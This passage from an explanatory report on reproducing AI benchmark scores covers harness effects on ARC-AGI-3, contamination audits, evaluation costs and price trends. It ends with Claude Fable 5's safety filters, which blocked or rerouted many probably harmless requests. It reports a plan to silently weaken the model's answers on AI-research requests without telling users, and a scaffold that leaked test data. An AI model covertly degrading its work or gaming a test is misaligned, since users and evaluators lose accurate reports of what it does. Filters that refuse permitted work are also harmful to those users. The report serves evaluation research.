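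ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Extra compute could also account for much of the gap on FrontierMath, but the scaffold, the problems and the model had all changed too. To separate these effects, someone would have had to run the December version on Epoch AI's 290 problems, and OpenAI never sold access to that version.

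OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure for o3, close to what Epoch AI later measured, but people mostly repeated the 25% headline figure. That figure was probably a real result, but it came from a system that customers could not buy, using more compute than most would have paid for.

Neither figure says much about current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level.

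### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A dispute over ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest benchmark, is easier to understand because ARC Prize tested the same model in both setups and published the results side by side. The benchmark consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize has made 25 demonstration games public. It tests leading models on a separate "semi-private" set, which it sends to a developer's API only if the developer agrees not to retain the data.

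In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

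OpenAI reran the public games through its Responses API with two changes. The model kept its reasoning from move to move, and a summary replaced older material when the history grew too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that it trains its models with these settings and that customers use the models this way in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so a test without the settings measures something few people use.

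ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize had decided to report two results. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists Astra's scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

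| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the opening summary of its launch announcement, OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and does not mention the harness. The score is accurate and was measured by a third party, but a reader could easily compare it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from ARC Prize's official Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still much higher than Sol's score.

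The harness affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, even with no reasoning. On the Standard harness, its score varied by 45 points across levels, and it did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting, so the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. That variation could change the order of the adapter scores, which are within about 3 points of each other, but it could hardly explain a gap between the harnesses of 36 points or more at every level.

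The 99.9% score required both a better model and a setup that let it remember, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in attributing the score to the software around the model. With the same two features, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize considers these harder than the semi-private games, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of about 60 points.

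Scores for the next release also depended on the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. The list does not name the harness, and it puts these scores in the same column as Sol's 7.78%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter for its 100%. On the Standard harness it scored 70.3% and lost its lead to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% there.

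Which score to use depends on the purpose. The adapter score is the better guide for someone building an agent on OpenAI's API, because they can turn on the same features. The argument for the Standard harness is that it keeps the setup around the model constant, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize also can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it can't check what the model carries from one move to the next.

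Evaluators have good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had built knowledge of a particular game into that harness. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of any game, and Astra's 99.9% came from non-public games. The objection that a harness does the model's thinking for it is therefore much weaker here.

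### What a matching score leaves open

A re-run can reproduce a score without supporting the developer's claim about it. Developers commonly claim that a model is "state of the art", which usually means that it has the highest average. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and applied three tests to the winner. Its lead had to be larger than a small fraction of the variation between tasks, it had to do better on more than 60% of tasks, and it had to stay ahead when a fifth of the tasks were removed. The winner failed at least one test in more than half of the comparisons.

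Requiring a model to pass all three is fairly strict, and Oh does not propose it as a condition for claiming progress. On the knowledge test MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where developers compete for first place. Using more of its 57 subjects did not help much. So an outsider who exactly reproduces two models' average scores may still have little evidence that one is broadly better.

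Contamination is harder to rule out, because a re-run reproduces the inflated score. Epoch AI's close matches with published GPQA Diamond scores are not evidence against contamination, because the questions have been public for years. Donahue's method can't detect it either.

Researchers have tried to find traces of training data through an API. Most methods need log probabilities, which major providers increasingly restrict. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki et al., 2026) describes a method that uses only the model's output. The auditor cuts off a document from the dataset being tested and asks the model for the next token. The auditor then asks again with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed in front, and records whether each guess matches the real text.

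The extracts tend to help with unfamiliar text, because they show its style and vocabulary, but they tend to get in the way with memorised text, where the model can already predict the next word. The contamination score is the share of changed guesses that the extracts turned from right to wrong. For example, the small open model Pythia-410M was trained on a certain patent document. On that document, the extracts helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. On a patent from 2025, which could not have been in its training data, they helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09.

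Only about 10% of positions change, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document from words that also appear in the extracts in the same order. With 100 documents and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 API calls.

The first test used 11 open models with known training data. Given one dataset that a model has seen and one that it hasn't, the method gives the seen one the higher score about 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.952, where 0.5 is guessing). Three earlier black-box methods had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.73. For single documents rather than whole datasets, the new method's AUC was closer to 0.75, so it is of little use for showing that a model saw one particular question. The unseen datasets were also newer than the seen ones, so some of the difference in scores could reflect differences in the text rather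 than memory.

The method did much worse on the models people most want to check. Lau and colleagues tested it on five models through commercial APIs: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two Claude models mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions, so the audit was unreliable. For the other three, datasets the models had very probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. On all five, MMLU scored no higher than the recent material, even though MMLU has been public since 2020 and has probably leaked into most training data.

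Lau and colleagues think the models have become too good for the test, because a strong model predicts so much ordinary text correctly without help that few guesses are left to change. The method also requires an API that lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn that feature for newer models. A clean result for a leading closed model therefore means very little at present. Lau and colleagues say even a positive result could not prove on its own that a developer had trained on specific data.

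The more practical check is to use questions the model cannot have seen. ARC Prize compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The developer has to receive those tasks for its model to answer them, even if it retains no data. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games because the public ones are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but with only 25 public games, the difference could easily be chance.

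Using new questions also adds sampling error that would cancel if both scores came from the same questions. If a model scored 85% on GPQA Diamond and 80% on 198 new questions of equal difficulty, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points, so the drop would not be statistically significant. To detect a 5-point drop with 80% power, the evaluator would need about 900 questions in each set, roughly twice as many as the full GPQA contains.

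## What a re-run costs

Averaging 16 runs of a test gives a steadier score than a single run, but it also multiplies most of the bill by 16. The full cost of a re-run is:

cost = questions × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + failed calls + staff time

The token counts are averages for one answer, and providers quote prices per million tokens. Researchers often estimate costs from token counts and quoted prices instead of adding up invoices, and their estimates are sometimes incomplete. For example, *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) prices all its experiments at DeepSeek V4 Pro's rates but leaves out cache discounts and the fees for the separate model that judged the results.

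### A bill for GPQA Diamond

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The table shows what 16 runs of GPQA Diamond would cost, assuming the model writes 10,000 tokens per answer, including its reasoning. The prompt length, failure rate and staff time are also assumptions.

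| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 198 × 16 answers of 10,000 tokens | $1,267 |
| Input | 300 tokens per question | $8 |
| Grading | A short program finds the letter in each reply | $0 |
| Failed calls | 5% of replies break off and need repeating | $64 |
| Staff time | 16 hours at $75 | $1,200 |
| Total | | $2,539 |

Output accounts for nearly all of the API charges, and its length is hard to predict. At 30,000 tokens per answer, the output for all 16 runs would cost about $3,800. A single run at 10,000 tokens per answer costs $79, so an evaluator can measure the typical length on one run before paying for the other 15. The staff estimate could be further off than any of the others. The work might take an hour for someone with a working harness, but weeks for someone who has to guess a developer's unpublished settings.

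The length of the answers depends heavily on reasoning effort. Franzen reports Anthropic's own figures for FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's code. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort, where it scored lower than at the setting just below. Three attempts at each of the 132 tasks would therefore cost about $2,700 at high effort or $17,700 at maximum effort. An outsider checking a developer's claim has to use the setting the claim is about, even if a cheaper one is available.

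Grading costs more when the answers are open-ended, because the evaluator usually pays for a second model to mark them. Safety filters can also raise the cost. The Decoder reports that Anthropic charges for requests that its filters reroute from Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but Artificial Analysis saw it in about 8% of the tasks in its suite, mostly on science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the rate was 9%. Running the whole exam cost about $2,200, including the rerouted requests, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

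### Why agent tasks cost more

A GPQA question takes one request. An agent task takes many, because the agent issues a command, reads the result and then chooses its next step. The model needs the earlier steps to make that choice, so the scaffold usually resends the whole history with every request.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500. Over 50 steps, the input comes to

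50 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2.7 million tokens,

even though the history is only about 100,000 tokens long at the end. At Fable 5.2's prices, the input would cost $21.60 and the output $1. If the agent took 100 steps, the input would cost $83.20, nearly four times as much, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores its processing of a text and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store new text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it. In the 50-step example, 103,000 tokens are new and the other 2.6 million are repeats, so the input would cost $1.55. The whole task would cost $2.55 instead of $22.60.

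A scaffold loses part of the discount if it edits or shortens the beginning of the history, because the text no longer matches what the provider stored and the evaluator pays the higher rate again. The same can happen if the agent waits more than five minutes for a program to finish, unless the evaluator has paid $16 per million tokens for one-hour storage.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it cut the price of reusing cached text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimates that this reduced the cost of an average task in its suite from $5.16 to $3.76, which implies that the model reused about 1.9 million tokens per task. Caching matters much less on simple question-and-answer tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) leaves cached tokens out of its cost estimates for GPQA Diamond because there were so few, but includes them for SWE-bench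 Verified, where they made up a significant part of the cost.

### Artificial Analysis's bills

Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmarks on each new model, and its bills are among the best public records of what independent testing costs. The table's 2025 figures come from *Benchmarking Costs Climb* and *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, two articles from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The last row is an estimate based on token counts.

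| Model | Date of the record | Cost of the whole suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | $109 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2025 | $345 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | $1,485 |
| o1 | 2025 | $2,767 |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | Late 2025 | $859 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | Late 2025 | $1,201 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | $1,498 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | About $6,228 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | November 2026 | At least about $16,700 |

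Reasoning caused the first big increase in the cost of a re-run. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, produced more than 44 million tokens on the suite, compared with about 5.5 million for GPT-4o. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 models without reasoning, or roughly $30 each.

For Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. The output would cost $11,000. The input would cost more than $5,660, the price of reading every token from the cache, because tokens must enter the cache before they can be reused. If 5% of the input were new and the rest reused, the total would be about $30,500. Without caching, it would be about $237,000.

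Artificial Analysis also reports a cost of $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2. This is a weighted average, so multiplying it by the suite's 5,156 tasks would give a total that is far too high, about $137,000 before counting repeats. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives 132 long coding tasks the same total weight as 3,000 short knowledge questions.

The bills in the table also don't measure how fast the cost of a fixed test has risen, because Artificial Analysis kept changing its suite. The early 2025 bills, such as o1's, cover seven benchmarks. Artificial Analysis gave more weight to agent tasks in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and replaced or upgraded several benchmarks again in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

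The reported cost of running a model can change when the benchmark does. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost $3.76 per task. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported $7.63, and by 27 October the figure was $13.04. The model's score also fell from 66 to 53 between the first two reports, so the tests must have changed. The averaging method also changed at some point after June, when Artificial Analysis still divided the total cost by the number of tasks, without weights. A reader who compared only the first and last figures might think the price had more than tripled in two months.

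Comparisons within one version are safer. In October's version, the ten highest-scoring models cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 58 points at $10.04, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task and scored 35. Fable 5.2's $26.54 is about twice what Fable 5.1 cost on nearly the same suite, even though Anthropic had cut its token prices by 20%. The new model must have used far more tokens.

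### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and other large bills

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports some of the most detailed published costs for agent tests. Its 21,730 runs, each an agent's attempt at one task, cost about $40,000 in total. They covered nine models and nine benchmarks, including coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Running the tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the waiting time from weeks to hours.

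The average run cost about $1.84, but costs varied widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and scaffold. A pass through 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified cost between $4 and $1,600.

More expensive agents were often no more accurate. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. Kapoor and Stroebl also found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. A customer can use such results to choose a cheaper agent, but someone checking a published score has to pay for the combination the developer used, even if it is expensive.

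The $40,000 paid for one pass through each combination. Hugging Face estimates that eight passes would cost eight times as much, about $320,000. Caching might reduce that, because at least some of the leaderboard's costs, including the $2,829 for GAIA, don't include any cache discount. On the other hand, the original budget didn't cover today's most expensive models.

The $46,000 "independent reproduction" that Hugging Face also cites doesn't seem to have involved paying for the runs again. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) added up the leaderboard's own recorded costs for 242 agent runs, each a full pass through one benchmark. The total is higher than $40,000 because the leaderboard had added more runs. The paper's median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks, about $800, is more useful to an outsider.

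PaperBench is more expensive because the agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including their experiments. According to Hugging Face, a pass with OpenAI's o1 cost about $8,000 in API fees, or $400 per paper. Grading added $66 per paper with a small model as the judge, because the benchmark has 8,316 criteria to check. With o1 as the judge, grading would have cost about $830 per paper, more than twice the cost of the replication attempt. The total with the cheaper judge, including hardware, was about $9,500. OpenAI also published a version that grades the code without running it, which costs about $4,200 but doesn't test whether the replication works.

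Running benchmarks was already expensive before agents and reasoning models. In 2022, Stanford's HELM project tested 30 language models on 42 scenarios. Hugging Face puts the API fees at between $85 and $10,926 per model, and the total value of the fees and computing time at roughly $100,000. The highest fee was for AI21's J1-Jumbo, which would be of little practical interest today.

### Price trends

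Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025, but that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive per year.

The bill for testing the best model can rise even as computation gets cheaper, because the best model keeps changing. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 10 but the new leader uses 100 times as much, the bill rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rise in testing costs to larger models and longer reasoning.

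The evidence for a rising price at the frontier is fairly thin. Only five to seven models per benchmark held the record during the period, so one unusually expensive model could shift the trend a lot. The average cost across all models on SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat. The evidence for falling prices varies by benchmark. The estimated drop for GPQA Diamond is 5.3-fold per year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), but the interval for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that it is consistent with no drop.

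Epoch AI found an even faster decline. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents per question. It calls the model o3, but the date suggests o3-mini, since o3 came out in April. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of $0.0004 per question for GPT-5.6 Luna, which reached about the same score in mid-2026. Sixteen runs of the whole test would have cost about $950 with the first model and $1.27 with the second.

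These savings are of limited help in checking claims. To verify the older model's 75% score, an outsider has to run the older model and pay its price, because Luna's score is evidence only about Luna.

A re-run uses the same model, so the relevant price trend is that of individual models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed 21,024 posted API prices and found that the prices of individual models fell by only about 7% per year from January 2025 to July 2026. Quality-adjusted prices per token fell by about 40% per year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), but all of that decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. These are list prices, so large customers with private discounts may have seen a different trend.

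It is less clear what happened to the price per completed task. Zhu reported a result in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it in November because the data did not establish it. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to earlier months. In the new version, some estimates show a rise and others a fall, and all their intervals include zero. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest at some level of performance, so they can't refute Epoch AI's 13-fold decline.

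An evaluator can save money on preparation by debugging the harness on a cheaper model such as GPT-5.6 Luna, where a full pass through GPQA Diamond costs about 8 cents, and switching to the expensive model once the harness works. Graders can also become cheaper as smaller models improve, but the evaluator then has to check that the new grader gives the same marks as the old one.

### Asking fewer questions

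The simplest way to reduce a bill is to ask fewer questions, and *item response theory* offers a way to choose them. Psychologists developed it to analyse exams. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers estimate these values from the answers of many models that have already taken the test.

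The information an answer gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of getting the question right. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much. An evaluator can therefore drop many very easy and very hard questions while losing little information, and use the fitted curves to predict how the model would have done on them.

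Ordinary question-and-answer tests can be re-run with far less computation. Hugging Face describes the tinyBenchmarks method, which reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Other researchers found that HELM could use 100 to 200 times less computation and still rank the models in nearly the same order. They proposed testing every model with little computation at first, then using more only for the highest-ranked ones.

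Much of the saving comes from accepting a less precise score. For a model that scores 85%, a score from 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions would differ from the full score by about 3 points on average, so an error of 2 points is a useful but modest improvement. A re-run with a 2-point error could not detect the average gap of 1.1 points between developers' scores and Epoch AI's on GPQA Diamond.

The method also assumes that a new model finds the same questions easy and hard as earlier models did. That may not hold for a model that has memorised part of the test or is unusually strong in one subject, and outsiders would particularly want to detect such cases. Developers could also tune their models to the subset if it became widely known.

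Agent tests are harder to shorten, partly because they start with fewer tasks, each of which is long and gives results that vary from run to run. Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. Hugging Face reports that this cuts the cost of testing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the ranking of agents. At that rate, the $320,000 version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would still cost about $91,000 to $160,000.

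Ndzomga found that predictions of agents' absolute scores became less accurate when the scaffold changed, while their order stayed fairly stable. A subset of medium-difficulty tasks might therefore be enough for a buyer choosing between two agents, but not for someone checking whether a developer's 62% should have been 57%. A much stronger new agent might also solve nearly all the tasks in the subset, and the evaluator would then need the harder ones to measure its ability.

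### Batch discounts and shared logs

Some providers offer a discount for batch requests, where the customer submits many prompts at once and collects the replies later. A 50% discount would reduce the output cost of the GPQA example from $1,267 to about $634. Because the questions don't depend on one another, batching only delays the results. Batching works badly for agents, because each step has to wait for the reply to the previous one, so a 50-step task would need 50 batches. The evaluator also has to assume that the batch service runs the same model in the same way as the live endpoint. DeepSeek also charges less outside peak hours.

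Reusing someone else's results costs even less. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish only an average score. They could instead share the underlying answers and logs through Every Eval Ever, the repository discussed earlier.

Researchers can find mistakes in existing logs without making new API calls. Kapoor and Stroebl published 2.5 billion tokens of logs from their leaderboard. When the team analyzed the logs, they found that one scaffold for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench had leaked test data, and they removed it in December 2025. Another researcher could use the same logs to try a different scoring rule or look for replies that hit the token limit.

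Hugging Face claims in an article that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That seems doubtful, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, and Ndzomga's filter already saves at least half on agent tests. The claim makes more sense for benchmarks that require the agent to train a model, since nobody has found a general way to shorten those. The article also promotes Every Eval Ever as the format its writers use, so they have an interest in the comparison.

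Outsiders can use shared logs to check a developer's scoring, but not whether the endpoint produced the replies. If the developer supplied the logs, outsiders have to trust that they are genuine and complete. Even genuine logs become outdated when the provider changes the model, and publishing a benchmark's questions along with the answers makes contamination more likely. A sensible compromise would be to take most of the results from the logs and re-run a random sample. Re-running 10% of the GPQA example would cost about $127.

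### Who pays

Gundlach and colleagues argue that high costs have pushed independent testing away from universities and towards private companies such as Artificial Analysis. They value these companies' work but criticise them for publishing little about benchmark costs and past prices. Since their paper came out in March 2026, Artificial Analysis has begun to publish the cost per task for every model it tests.

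Moving the work to companies changes who might influence it. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* calls on the AI industry to support independent benchmarking organisations, and discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, invests in Artificial Analysis. His investment doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a company that funds an evaluator may also have products for it to test. OpenAI, for example, funded Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath and later announced o3's score on the benchmark.

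Developers can also help evaluators without giving them money. Free API credits would cover most of the cost of a large test, and early access lets an evaluator publish results on release day, when readers are most interested. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) says that the company "supported Anthropic to evaluate Claude Opus 5 ahead of release". Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the company tested all five effort settings before the launch. Testing at maximum effort cost $17.79 per task on the company's own benchmark of long office projects.

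An evaluator who depends on such help has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. False scores seem unlikely, since anyone with an account could expose them after the release. The pressure is more likely to affect which tests the evaluator runs, how favourably it describes the results and whether it publishes a disappointing one on launch day. Artificial Analysis calls Fable 5.2 "particularly expensive" and "notably slow" on its page for the model, and ranks it last of 73 models on cost, which is some evidence against a strong effect there.

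Early access also creates a technical problem, because the developer controls the test endpoint and might change the model before customers can use it. Evaluators can check for this by repeating a small part of the test after the release, using an ordinary account they pay for themselves. They can also disclose any credits, early access, investments and rights to review the results before publication, so that readers can judge the risk of bias.

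For many organisations, money is probably not the main obstacle. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million, so even the $320,000 leaderboard would add less than 1%. A large company choosing a model for thousands of employees could easily justify $1,267 for GPQA Diamond or $9,500 for PaperBench. A government could pay for the full leaderboard several times a year but might struggle to hire people who can run it well. Some people who call evaluation too expensive also want bigger budgets for themselves, which is a reason to look at the actual bills.

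The same sums are a serious problem for academics and journalists. Hugging Face notes that a single run of GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget, and a study that runs six models three times each multiplies that by 18. What a small budget can check depends mostly on the type of claim. At Fable 5.2's prices, $500 would pay for six runs of GPQA Diamond with 10,000-token answers, but only 11 attempts at FrontierCode tasks at maximum effort. Tests of which model an endpoint serves can be much cheaper, because they usually need only short replies.

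## Cases where users got a different model from the one scored

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a name that could refer to either of two models, although someone who pays to re-run a benchmark expects the endpoint's name to identify only one.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two have the same weights, but only a small group of approved partners, mostly defenders of critical software, could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for risky requests and stop the main model from answering them. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its output, and the development of leading AI models.

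Anthropic's products handled flagged requests in different ways. According to its *System Card* (2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The API refused them and gave a reason, unless the customer had switched on a fallback. Some other interfaces always used the fallback and recorded it only in the session log. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worked this way, so evaluators who used it had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task.

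Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which said that Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on requests about building leading AI models, for example by altering the prompt, instead of handing them to another model. Users would not be told. After criticism, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with an ordinary fallback on 11 June. For the two days before that, an evaluator testing Fable 5 on such work could have measured a weakened model with no sign of it in the replies.

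Anthropic's main argument for the filters is that defenders and attackers use the same skills. A model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of vaccine research, which can require growing the pathogen. The company deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless because narrower filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also considered an answer from Opus 4.8 better than a refusal. Interconnects accepts the cybersecurity and biology filters as consistent with Anthropic's stated aims, but sees the hidden limits on AI research as a way to protect the company's lead. That criticism is partly persuasive, since the people affected included potential competitors.

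### How often the filters stepped in

The filters stepped in much more often on some benchmarks than in ordinary use, according to figures from Anthropic and outside evaluators.

| Where | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, according to Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions |
| GDPval-AA, a test of office work | 2% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis's whole suite | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of tasks |
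| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work, run by Anthropic | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam, long professional tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Roughly 40% of questions, estimated from its two scores |

These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because most customers rarely ask about organic chemistry or software exploits, while benchmark designers favor hard questions from those fields. Buyers can't predict refusals in their own work from either the 5% or the 40% without looking at what that work involves.

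### How evaluators coped

Artificial Analysis (2026) switched on the fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and counted every answer, whichever model wrote it. The combined score on its index was 64.9, the highest at the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions, so it could have contributed at most 9 of those 53 points, and about 4 if it did as well on them as on the rest of the exam. Fable 5's own answers were therefore probably enough to keep it in first place.

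Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with the fallback to Opus 4.8 and with refusals counted as failures. Its overall index was nearly the same either way (75.14% with the fallback, 74.92% without), but on GPQA Diamond it dropped from 93.18% and second place with the fallback to 55.56% and 94th place without it. Correct answers by Opus 4.8 account for all of that difference.

Agents' Last Exam, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and used the logs to separate the tasks it completed alone from those Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over, and the composite was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the reported 35% refusal rate. If all tasks counted equally,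 a composite of 22.0% would mean that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15% of them. The team may have weighted the tasks, or counted some refusals that did not lead to a handover.

Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, excluded the refused tasks from its comparison and disclosed that it had done so. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Fable 5 refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 completed. Counting those as zeros would have lowered Fable 5's average to about 90.3, probably putting it behind Opus 4.8.

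ARC Prize did not run its verified tests because of another condition attached to the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days on every platform that offers the model, and that customers cannot opt out. Anthropic wants the records to detect misuse spread over many requests, and promises not to train on them and to log any staff access. The policy still conflicted with ARC Prize's requirement of a no-retention promise for its semi-private tasks, since a leak would spoil those tasks for every later model as well as Fable 5.

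An outsider can't verify either kind of promise, but a provider that stores no data has less to leak. Other evaluators also withheld private questions from Fable 5. By November ARC Prize was publishing scores for Fable 5.2, so it had presumably reached an arrangement with Anthropic.

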